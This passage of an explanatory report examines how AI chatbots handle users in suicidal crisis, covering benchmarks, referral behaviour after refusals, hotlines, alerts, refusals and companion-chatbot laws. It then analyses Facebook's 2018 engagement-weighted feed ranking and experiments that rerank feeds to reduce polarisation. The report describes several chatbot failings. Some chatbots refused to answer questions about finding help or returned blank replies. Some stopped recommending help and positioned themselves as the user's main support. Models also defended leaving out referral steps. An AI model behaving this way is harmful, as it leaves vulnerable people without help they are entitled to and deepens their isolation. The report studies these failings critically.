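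The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4 per cent, and the median model scored 71.4 per cent. Models were better at avoiding harm than at taking useful steps. The median model met 94.5 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful suggestions, 70.3 per cent of those on directing users to help, and 46 per cent of those on de-escalation, meaning practical steps to reduce distress.

In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinician wanted for connecting the user with help. Nix (2026), in the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, summarises this as frequently failing to refer users to resources. This is misleading, because Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that in 94.5 per cent the model had offered some route to human help, though sometimes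 only earlier in the conversation. Most failures involved incomplete or generic advice, which is less worrying than the 5.5 per cent in which the model offered no route to help.

The top-ranked model also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words against 320 for the group. Longer replies have more chances to meet criteria, and adjusting for length moved the model to seventh place. That adjustment may be too harsh, since useful advice takes up space, but a person in crisis may not want to read such a long reply.

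Models may leave out some steps because their standard of good care differs from the clinicians'. Rein and colleagues showed each model its own reply, which had failed a criterion, alongside one that met it. The models usually identified the reply that met the criterion when they were given its wording, but otherwise they tended to choose their own. When the criterion was directing users to help, 39 per cent of the models' written explanations defended leaving that step out. Explanations written afterwards may not reveal why a model wrote its original reply. The study did not measure what happened to users, so it cannot show whether the clinicians' standard was better.

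### Refer the person or keep talking

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested what follows a referral. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. In 99.7 per cent of conversations the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply, nearly always naming a specific service. After the user refused, the chatbots behaved very differently, as three of them show:

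| Chatbot | Conversations where it still recommended outside help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Replies after a refusal that offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked, but it almost always stopped recommending help after one refusal. It recommended help again in 76 per cent of conversations once the user had changed the subject. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues compared two versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. The scripted user never explained or softened a refusal, though a real person might, and consumer apps may add safeguards that these tests did not include.

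People who favour referral point out that a chatbot can't visit someone, treat an illness or check on them next week. Suicide prevention courses for the public teach people to connect a person in danger with help, not to become that person's main support. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots which stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. A lonely user may welcome that support and have even less reason to contact anyone else.

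Those who favour more conversation reply that many people will refuse help at first, and people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek it. Someone who is given the same phone number after every message may feel dismissed and leave. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* that one model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as the signs of risk increased, which is the opposite of good clinical practice.

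A referral can also interrupt treatment. In prolonged exposure therapy, a patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail and learns to tolerate the distress. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from this therapy. The models often calmed the patient too early, offered false reassurance or inserted crisis resources into a controlled exercise. At the highest severity, three of the four scored between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. This is a good reason to design therapy software differently, but a general chatbot has more reason to be cautious because it usually can't tell whether a therapist is supervising the user.

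When someone refuses to seek outside help, a chatbot can keep talking, ask why they don't want to call anyone, and suggest a friend or doctor if a hotline is what puts them off. Of 8,818 replies that urged users to seek outside help after a refusal, only 2 per cent asked what was stopping them. Nobody has tested which approach leads more people to get help, so clinicians who disagree about how hard to press cannot yet settle the matter with evidence.

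### Hotlines and local services

DistressBench assumes that users are in the United States, and Rein and colleagues warn that its scores do not show whether a model is safe elsewhere. One of their sample criteria gives credit for naming 988, the American crisis line, which also works in Canada but not in Britain or India. Training a model on such criteria could raise its score while making it worse for most of the world's users.

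In one of Nepal and colleagues' conversations, Claude Opus 5 gave American and British helpline numbers and a website for finding services elsewhere. This is safer than assuming one country, but it leaves a person in crisis to search for help. A company could use the person's location to choose the right number, though this would reduce the user's privacy. Even the right helpline may be closed at night or not offer the caller's language. Where services are scarce, a relative, a neighbour or a local clinic may be a better suggestion, although the third psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study would point out that the chatbot doesn't know whom the user can trust.

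### Alert someone or respect confidence

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent if ChatGPT detects signs that a teenager may be in serious danger and a human reviewer agrees. These alerts raise the same dispute as Meta's alerts to parents.

The dispute is harder with adults, who usually have a right to decide who knows about their health. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who, before she died, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. After a death like hers, relatives may reasonably ask why the chatbot alerted nobody. Therapists promise confidentiality, but in many places they may, and sometimes must, break it if a patient is in serious and immediate danger.

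However, a therapist usually knows the patient and can judge how serious a statement is. ChatGPT receives text from over a million people a week who show signs of risk, so sending alerts about all of them would lead to a huge number of mistakes, as on Facebook. The woman in Chatterjee's report may also have confided in ChatGPT because it would not tell anyone. Users could choose a contact in advance, but the most isolated people may have nobody to name.

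### Refuse information or answer adults

Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues tested whether chatbots agree with clinicians about which questions on suicide are dangerous. They took 30 questions that experts had rated for risk and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each one 100 times. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* summarises the results. None of the chatbots directly answered the very high-risk questions, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk ones. Between these extremes, ChatGPT directly answered 78 per cent of high-risk questions and 73 per cent of low-risk ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Gemini was reluctant to answer at any level of risk.

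ChatGPT also tended to avoid direct answers to questions about getting help, including one about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Refusing to answer such a question is a failure, even though a simple safety test might count it as a success. The researchers recorded only whether each answer was direct, not whether it was helpful, and they tested models from October 2024 that companies have since replaced. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review of this and similar research, found the same weakness at intermediate levels of risk. In one study it covers, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran described to it, regardless of urgency.

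A test that rewards refusal can also hide mistakes, because it counts blank replies as safe. One model in DistressBench returned no reply in 34.2 per cent of conversations where a user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8 per cent of those about planning a suicide.

Some people argue that chatbots should refuse more often because a user in crisis can easily claim to be a novelist or a nurse. Suicidal crises can be short, so even a small delay in finding dangerous information might save a life. Others reply that nurses, novelists, researchers and worried parents greatly outnumber people who lie about their reasons, and that treating every adult with suspicion discourages honest conversation. Nearly everyone accepts that a chatbot should not explain how to end a life, so the dispute is mainly about factual information and fiction about suicide.

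Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed different rules for different ages in September 2025. ChatGPT would help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but would not discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing. These rules depend on estimating users' ages correctly and do not help with adults who are themselves in danger. The requests for fiction or farewell letters that Transluce found difficult can come from a novelist, a person in crisis, or a dying patient who has arranged a legal assisted death.

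### What companion-chatbot laws require

Legislators have started writing some of these choices into law. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. The definition may also cover general assistants that people use for company.

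An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows are minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has a similar law, which took effect in November 2025.

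From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have counted how often operators detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. It would also have required regular independent audits. Legislators then changed the count to referrals and replaced the audits with self-reporting. Another California Legislature analysis notes that the bill lost some support after these changes.

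### The lawsuits

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died. She alleged that the product was unsafe for children and had contributed to his death. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it along with several similar cases.

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was responsible for his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that the boy had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some over deaths and others over psychological harm.

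The parents' case and OpenAI's figure can both be accurate about what ChatGPT wrote, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give harmful replies in between. A court has to decide whether the company was legally at fault, which depends on more than the number of referrals.

### Whether the referral is replacing the outcome

A referral is an attractive target because people can count it. In DistressBench, clinicians agreed most often on whether a reply contained something specific, such as a crisis service or a disclaimer. They gave the same verdict on 89.5 per cent of the criteria about resources but on only 75.1 per cent of those about recognising distress. A company that wants reliable training data, a regulator that wants comparable reports and a lawyer who wants evidence all have reason to prefer a target they can count.

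Giving someone a crisis line's number is a sensible step. In a 2007 study of American crisis lines, Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that callers were less suicidal at the end of the call than at the start, though the study had no comparison group, so some of them might have improved anyway. But Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide call it.

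Suppose two chatbots each refer 1,000 people at risk. The first gives a crisis line's number and repeats it when people refuse, and 50 of them contact someone. The second asks what is stopping them and suggests alternatives, and 150 contact someone. California's annual report would show 1,000 referrals for each chatbot, or more for the first if repeated notices counted. The total would also rise if an operator showed the notice to everyone who mentioned feeling sad.

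The evidence so far suggests that referrals have become a weak way to tell good chatbots from bad ones, because almost every chatbot now makes one in its first reply. The large differences appear later in the conversation. The spread of referrals does not show that companies improved them at the expense of other care. Transluce found that newer models had also become less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, and OpenAI's guides cover much more than hotlines.

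A better measure would be whether users got help. A company could carefully design two kinds of reply, ask users who had agreed in advance to a follow-up whether they had spoken to anyone in the past week, and compare the answers between the two groups. Users who agreed might differ from those who did not, and speaking to someone is only a proxy for staying safe. The company would also have to contact people about very private conversations, which some users would see as care and others as surveillance.

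## Facebook's attempt to optimise for meaningful social interactions

Facebook's redesign of its main feed in January 2018 had a broader aim than preventing self-harm. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would be good for users' well-being, a goal hardly anyone opposes. Engineers chose "meaningful social interactions" as a proxy for well-being. Before the end of the year, Facebook staff were warning that the new ranking rewarded anger.

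### The research on active and passive use

Facebook justified the change with research that separates passive use of social media, such as scrolling and watching videos, from active use, such as messaging friends. A month before the redesign, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) argued in *Hard Questions* that passive use tends to make people feel worse and that interacting with people they care about tends to make them feel better.

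In one experiment, University of Michigan students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than those who posted or talked to friends there. In a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages and comments reported less loneliness and depression, especially if they did so with close friends. Broadcasting status updates did not have the same benefit.

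The first study was an experiment, but it was brief. In the second, people may have talked more because they already felt better. In 2022 Patti Valkenburg and colleagues reviewed 40 survey studies of active and passive use and found that most did not support the expected links with well-being.

Research available in 2017 showed that people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, yet Facebook went on to count likes as meaningful interactions. The benefits that Ginsberg and Burke describe came from contact with friends, which is very different from arguing with strangers under a news story.

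### How Facebook scored an interaction

In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri, who then ran the feed, announced that Facebook would predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. It would also favour posts from friends and family over posts from publishers, and demote posts that goaded people into commenting.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents in 2021 that explain how staff turned the goal of meaningful social interactions into numbers. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they had little over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and found that users cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. They also used experiments in which some people had received extra likes or comments to predict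 how much more those people would post. Because the experiments were about activity, a comment could get a high weight for encouraging its recipient to post again, whether or not it made them happier.

Facebook had a commercial reason to want more posts. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave.

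Staff measured the feed's success in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment was significant if it had about five different words. Metz reports that replies to event invitations were worth 15 points, but Hagey and Horwitz report 30.

Suppose Facebook could show 1,000 people either a photo of a neighbourhood picnic or an article attacking a plan to close a road. The numbers of interactions below are invented, but the points are Facebook's:

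| Interaction | Points each | Picnic photo | Angry article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 (200 points) | 20 (20 points) |
| "Love" or "angry" reactions | 5 | 20 (100 points) | 40 (200 points) |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 4 (20 points) | 10 (50 points) |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 (150 points) | 30 (900 points) |
| Total | | 229 (470 points) | 100 (1,170 points) |

The article gets fewer than half as many interactions as the photo but about two and a half times as many points, so a feed that ranks by expected points puts the article first. Changing the weight on comments would not easily alter this order, because the article ranks first at any weight above 2.

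Facebook also multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Assuming that interactions between friends kept their full value, the article would score 351 if only strangers argued about it, which is less than the photo, and 585 if members of the same group did, which is still more. The multiplier did not discourage bitter arguments among relatives.

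The basic formula gave a long insult as many points as a long message of sympathy. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists leaked documents that include a plan to stop bullying comments from counting towards the score.

### What staff and political parties reported

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles about self-care and animals struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's analysts found a similar pattern. Links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites drew more clicks when the comments on them were more negative.

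Political parties in several European countries told Facebook they had changed their posts to suit the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in India and Taiwan.

These accounts are good evidence that politicians believed angry posts did better on Facebook, but parties also have reason to blame Facebook for their own choices. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but the rise followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of it.

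The change had benefits. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said the quality of their feed had fallen.

The proxy also suited some countries better than others. In Myanmar, people saw a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, yet Facebook gave it the same weight as "love". In India, relying on the metric reduced the number of people using Facebook on Android each day. By late September 2018, Facebook had chosen a different balance of content for 11 countries, with more video. The company made this change to keep people using the app, so the change does not show which feed was better for them.

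### What Facebook reversed

Facebook gradually reduced the weight it gave to angry reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that it cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In 2019, staff found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, but managers rejected a proposal to give different emotions different weights. Some employees also defended angry posts, which they said might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

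In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and counted "love" and "sad" as two likes each. Staff had consulted the communications department about whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. After the cut, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. In the picnic example, the new weights would still leave the article ahead by 970 points to 410, because most of its points come from comments.

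Facebook's ranking had favoured posts predicted to keep drawing comments and shares as they spread from user to user. In spring 2020 the company removed this boost for political and health posts, after early tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Staff proposed extending the change, but according to an internal memo Zuckerberg did not want to if it caused a "material tradeoff" with the meaningful social interactions metric. Facebook had adopted that metric to improve well-being, but then used it as a reason to reject a change that might have done so.

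Facebook also demoted posts that its software flagged as harmful, sometimes by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that a few scored as much as a billion. Half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed. A constraint that kept flagged posts out of the top positions would have worked whatever their scores.

From 2021 Facebook tested giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) traced the wider reduction in news using more than five million posts by 40 news organisations. Showing less news reduces angry arguments but also hides calm reporting. In January 2025 Meta said it would bring political content back.

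### Facebook's defence

Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes a spokesperson as saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. The company said that engaging with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. In a note reproduced in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on the site. CBS News' *Idea That Facebook Prioritizes Profit Above Safety Is 'Just Not True'* (2021) also reports his argument that advertisers do not want their ads beside angry posts.

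Facebook is right that polarisation has older causes, but its staff had complained more narrowly that the ranking gave publishers and political parties a reason to be more negative. That can be true even if the ranking had little effect on polarisation overall. The point about advertisers makes it less likely that Facebook wanted anger, though the weights could still reward it by accident.

The documents conflict on how the change affected the time people spent on Facebook. Tests from August 2018 found that people spent less time there, as Zuckerberg said, but according to a later internal note, the change increased the time they spent looking at their feeds. Zuckerberg may have sincerely wanted both to improve well-being and to revive commenting, but the company resisted further changes when those aims conflicted.

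### Measuring the well-being of a community

Before the leak, Stray (2020) proposed in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* that companies measure well-being itself instead of counting comments. He noted that Facebook had not published any consultation with users about the change or any evaluation of the results.

Under Stray's proposal, a company identifies the community that an algorithm affects, including people who do not use it, and involves members of that community in choosing a measure. The company then uses the measure to judge product managers, train the algorithm, or both, and keeps checking the outcome. Judging managers matters because they could replace the ranked feed with a chronological one, while the algorithm can only rank posts differently.

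The measure could come from an existing set like the OECD's Better Life Index, which combines life satisfaction with statistics such as air pollution, voter turnout and the homicide rate. A feed has little influence on many of these, so a company would often have to create its own measure, as Facebook did, and could make similar mistakes. Stray warns that a measure of polarisation might improve only because a minority had stopped speaking.

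To estimate an algorithm's effect, researchers can compare users with non-users before and after a change:

effect = change among users − change among non-users

If users' average life satisfaction rose from 6.8 to 6.9 while non-users' rose from 6.9 to 7.1, the estimated effect would be 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, even though users had become more satisfied. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when nearly everyone in a country uses the service. Stray found no published example of the method. A company could also game the comparison by choosing the community, the dates or the survey question after seeing the results.

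### Whether well-being scales mean the same everywhere

One measure Stray discusses is a single question in which people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. He cites evidence that it is similarly reliable across cultures, but people in two countries can each answer consistently and still mean different things by a 7.

In 2006 Shigehiro Oishi compared how American and Chinese respondents answered the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks how far people agree with five statements. Even very satisfied Chinese respondents tended not to agree that they would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over, so an equally satisfied American could score higher. This did not explain the whole gap between the two groups' scores, since the Chinese group still appeared less satisfied when Oishi gave more weight to the statements that worked similarly in both countries.

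Seulki Jang and colleagues tested the same scale in 26 countries in 2017. A given rise in satisfaction increased people's answers by a similar amount everywhere, but on three of the five statements, equally satisfied people in different countries gave different answers. This suggests that a company can compare changes in satisfaction across countries more safely than levels. If the average answer rose from 4.0 to 4.5 in one country and from 5.0 to 5.2 in another, satisfaction probably rose more in the first, but people in the second may not be more satisfied.

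People can also disagree about which kind of well-being matters. In a study of 12 countries published in 2019, Kuba Krys and colleagues found that people in more individualistic societies reported higher personal life satisfaction. Individualism was less strongly linked to some measures of well-being that emphasised family or harmony with others. A feed that encouraged people to speak their minds might raise personal satisfaction but strain families, and a company would still have to decide which result it preferred even if the survey were better translated.

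### Asking what users want in the long run

Another approach leaves each user to decide what is valuable. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argues that feeds should serve "long-term user value". It defines this as what people want for themselves when they think ahead, rather than what they do on impulse. If a guest at a party empties a bowl of crisps but is trying to eat less, a host who keeps refilling the bowl has misread what the guest wants.

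Moehring and colleagues consider users' own settings the best evidence of long-term value. But only 1 or 2 per cent of people use them, according to Stray in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. So a company can also ask a sample of users whether particular posts were worth their time and train a model to predict how others would answer.

Moehring and colleagues want companies to test the results by keeping a "holdout" group of users on the old design for at least a year. Companies would compare this group with other users on satisfaction, harm and how many people still used the service, and an independent auditor would check the experiment. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) adds an outside check: surveys of regret, which researchers can run without a company's data.

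One reason for the audit is that a company could make its new feed look good by neglecting the old one, for instance by not retraining the models behind it. Even an honestly run experiment shows only whether the new feed is better than the old one, and both may be bad. A year may also be too short. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, told Hendrix that the measures Facebook had added to improve quality took two years to show a benefit in its business results.

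The share of users who regret using a service can fall without anyone's experience improving. If 300 of a service's 1,000 users regret using it and 150 of those 300 leave, the share drops from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent. A survey would therefore have to include people who had left. The wording of the survey question matters too. Moehring and colleagues cite a 2024 poll in which almost half of Generation Z users regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, but someone could enjoy using TikTok and still think that society would be better without it.

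Companies may prefer a more convenient definition of long-term value. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey-based measure of users' intention to return to a platform. Using it in ranking improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day live experiment. Two weeks is too short to show long-term value, and people also return to things they are trying to give up.

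Long-term user value covers only what the user wants. A person may think carefully and still be glad they spent years abusing opponents online, so a company needs other limits to protect the people being abused.

### Agreeing on design features

The Neely Center at the University of Southern California, where Iyer is managing director, tried to avoid defining good or harmful content. *Introducing the Neely Center Design Code for Social Media* describes design changes intended to give users more control, protect children through better default settings, improve publishers' incentives, and stop small groups of users from manipulating others. The code's early supporters included academics, civil society groups and people who had worked at Facebook, Twitter and Google. The code takes no position on whether governments should require the changes, and the center presents it as a minimum that a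 broad group can accept.

People who disagree about what counts as misinformation might all accept a daily limit on how many strangers a new account can message. This would resemble the agreements on particular cases that Sunstein describes. Such a rule is also easier to check than a company's claim to have improved well-being.

A feature that ignores content can still affect some kinds of content more than others. Facebook's points did not depend on a post's subject or opinion, but they favoured posts that people argued about. A limit on messages from new accounts would stop some harassment but would also slow down a new protest movement. Somebody has to measure how each feature affects people, and choosing what to measure reopens the disputes about definitions.

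The approach is also of limited use for self-harm content. A button that lets users ask for fewer posts of a certain kind helps someone who wants to avoid them, but a person in crisis may want more, and protecting that person still requires judging the content itself.

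## Reranking feeds to reduce political hostility

Facebook's staff found that their feed rewarded angry posts. Several groups of researchers have since tested whether a different ranking can make political opponents dislike each other less. They measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Many people would welcome a smaller gap, but reducing it has less support as a goal than preventing self-harm does. Some hostility is a response to real wrongs, and political scientists disagree about how much it damages democracy.

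### Turning a survey scale into a ranking rule

Social scientists have spent decades turning vague ideas such as trust and prejudice into survey questions. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) proposed that engineers reuse this work. They would pick a well-tested scale, rewrite it as instructions for a language model, check the model's ratings against those of trained people, and add the ratings to the feed's score. Chenyan Jia and colleagues, who tried this first, called the result a societal objective function.

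They started from a scale that Jan Voelkel and colleagues had used to study threats to American democracy. The scale has eight factors: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust, social distance from the other party, and biased evaluation of politicised facts.

The language model rated each post from 1 to 3 for partisan violence, based on whether it contained support for violence, name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A post with none of these got 1, a post with name-calling or emotion but no support for violence got 2, and a post with all three got 3. These instructions don't cover a post that calmly supports violence, and they give a merely emotional post a 2. The original questions were about people's own attitudes, so adapting them to posts required new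 decisions, some of them debatable. Still, the model's ratings matched those of experts well, and feeds that used them reduced partisan animosity in online experiments with a fixed set of posts.

### Ten days on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) applied the method to people's own feeds on X. A language model identified political posts, defined broadly to include news and social issues, and counted how many of the eight factors each one expressed. The researchers flagged any post with four or more.

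Suppose someone writes: "Their voters are all liars. I'd never be friends with one, and our senators should stop making deals with them." This could score 4, with one point each for animosity, distrust, social distance and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed only support for violence would score 1 and stay where it was in the feed. The rule doesn't list any weights, but counting the factors equally is still a choice of weights.

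The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024. For three days the extension only observed their feeds, and about a tenth of the posts they saw met the threshold. For the next seven days it changed the treatment groups' feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it inserted flagged posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds the extension did not change.

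Participants rated their feelings towards people in the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They also answered occasional questions that appeared in the feed itself. The table shows the differences from the control groups:

| Measure, in points out of 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
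| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth after the experiment to three or more years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the 2.1-point gain, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. But the two experiments changed feeds in opposite directions and got opposite results, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

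Calm and excitement did not change, and the differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it did not measure how long the change in warmth lasted. The reordering had no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reposted.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 election, tested chronological feeds, fewer reshares and fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarisation, possibly because they altered which posts people saw without specifically targeting hostile ones.

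### Five algorithms on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which tested five ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. It ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Jonathan Stray, who led the project, had earlier proposed measuring the well-being of communities. His team invited other researchers to submit algorithms, and a panel of academics helped choose three. The team added two of its own, built on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded the tests of those two.

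The sample consisted of 9,386 Americans who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. The extension sent the top of each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. A control group kept the platforms' usual ranking. The server delayed everyone's feed by the same half-second so that differences in loading speed wouldn't affect the results.

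The polarisation index combined two gaps: how much warmer people felt towards their own party's voters than towards the other party's, and how much more comfortable they were having friends from their own party. In the table, changes in the two indexes are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Algorithm | What it did | Polarisation | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
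|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar traits | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of either party | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
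| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

The pooled fall in polarisation, about 0.03 standard deviations, is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of this size would make someone in the middle of the sample less polarised than about 51 per cent of it. Of the five algorithms, only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had significant effects individually. The experiment could not show that these two worked better than the other three, because the differences between algorithms were too small to distinguish from chance.

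Stray and colleagues also report that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale. The gap averaged about 40 degrees. American polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this change would undo roughly two and a half years of the increase, but it is significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. It is also not directly comparable with the 2.1 points in the earlier study of X, although the researchers compare them, because the earlier figure measures only warmth towards the other party. The gap can also narrow because people cool towards their own. In the six-month experiment, people seemed both to warm towards the other party and to cool towards their own, but neither change was significant by itself.

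The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the algorithms had no effect on any of them, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), which is a reason for caution about a small effect. However, all five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction, and an earlier experiment by Ro'ee Levy found an effect of about the same size when people subscribed on Facebook to news outlets from the opposing political side.

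### What happened to time and experience

The paper's full title describes reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", but the effect on engagement varied by platform. Participants spent 0.32 minutes more a day on X, 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit. They averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit through the browser, so these changes are roughly 7 to 11 per cent. The result is encouraging for X, but Facebook's managers would see a loss, and nobody knows why the platforms differed.

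Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a statement by the same group as Bernstein and colleagues, predicted that feeds could improve on several values at once because companies had never measured most of those values directly. The results on X partly support this prediction. Polarisation fell and use rose, but people reported a slightly worse experience.

The paper's abstract describes that decline as an increase in negative experiences, while the main text describes it as a reduction in positive ones. The index combines answers to questions about both: whether people had recently felt a meaningful connection or learned something useful, and whether they had seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. The pooled score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, which does not show whether good experiences became rarer or bad ones more common.

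Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline in reported experience. News is often upsetting, and posts that contradict people's beliefs can be unpleasant to read. Both algorithms also showed posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had little chance to test the algorithms on users and refine them. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the better choice for a company, because it reduced polarisation about as much as Add News without a significant fall in reported experience.

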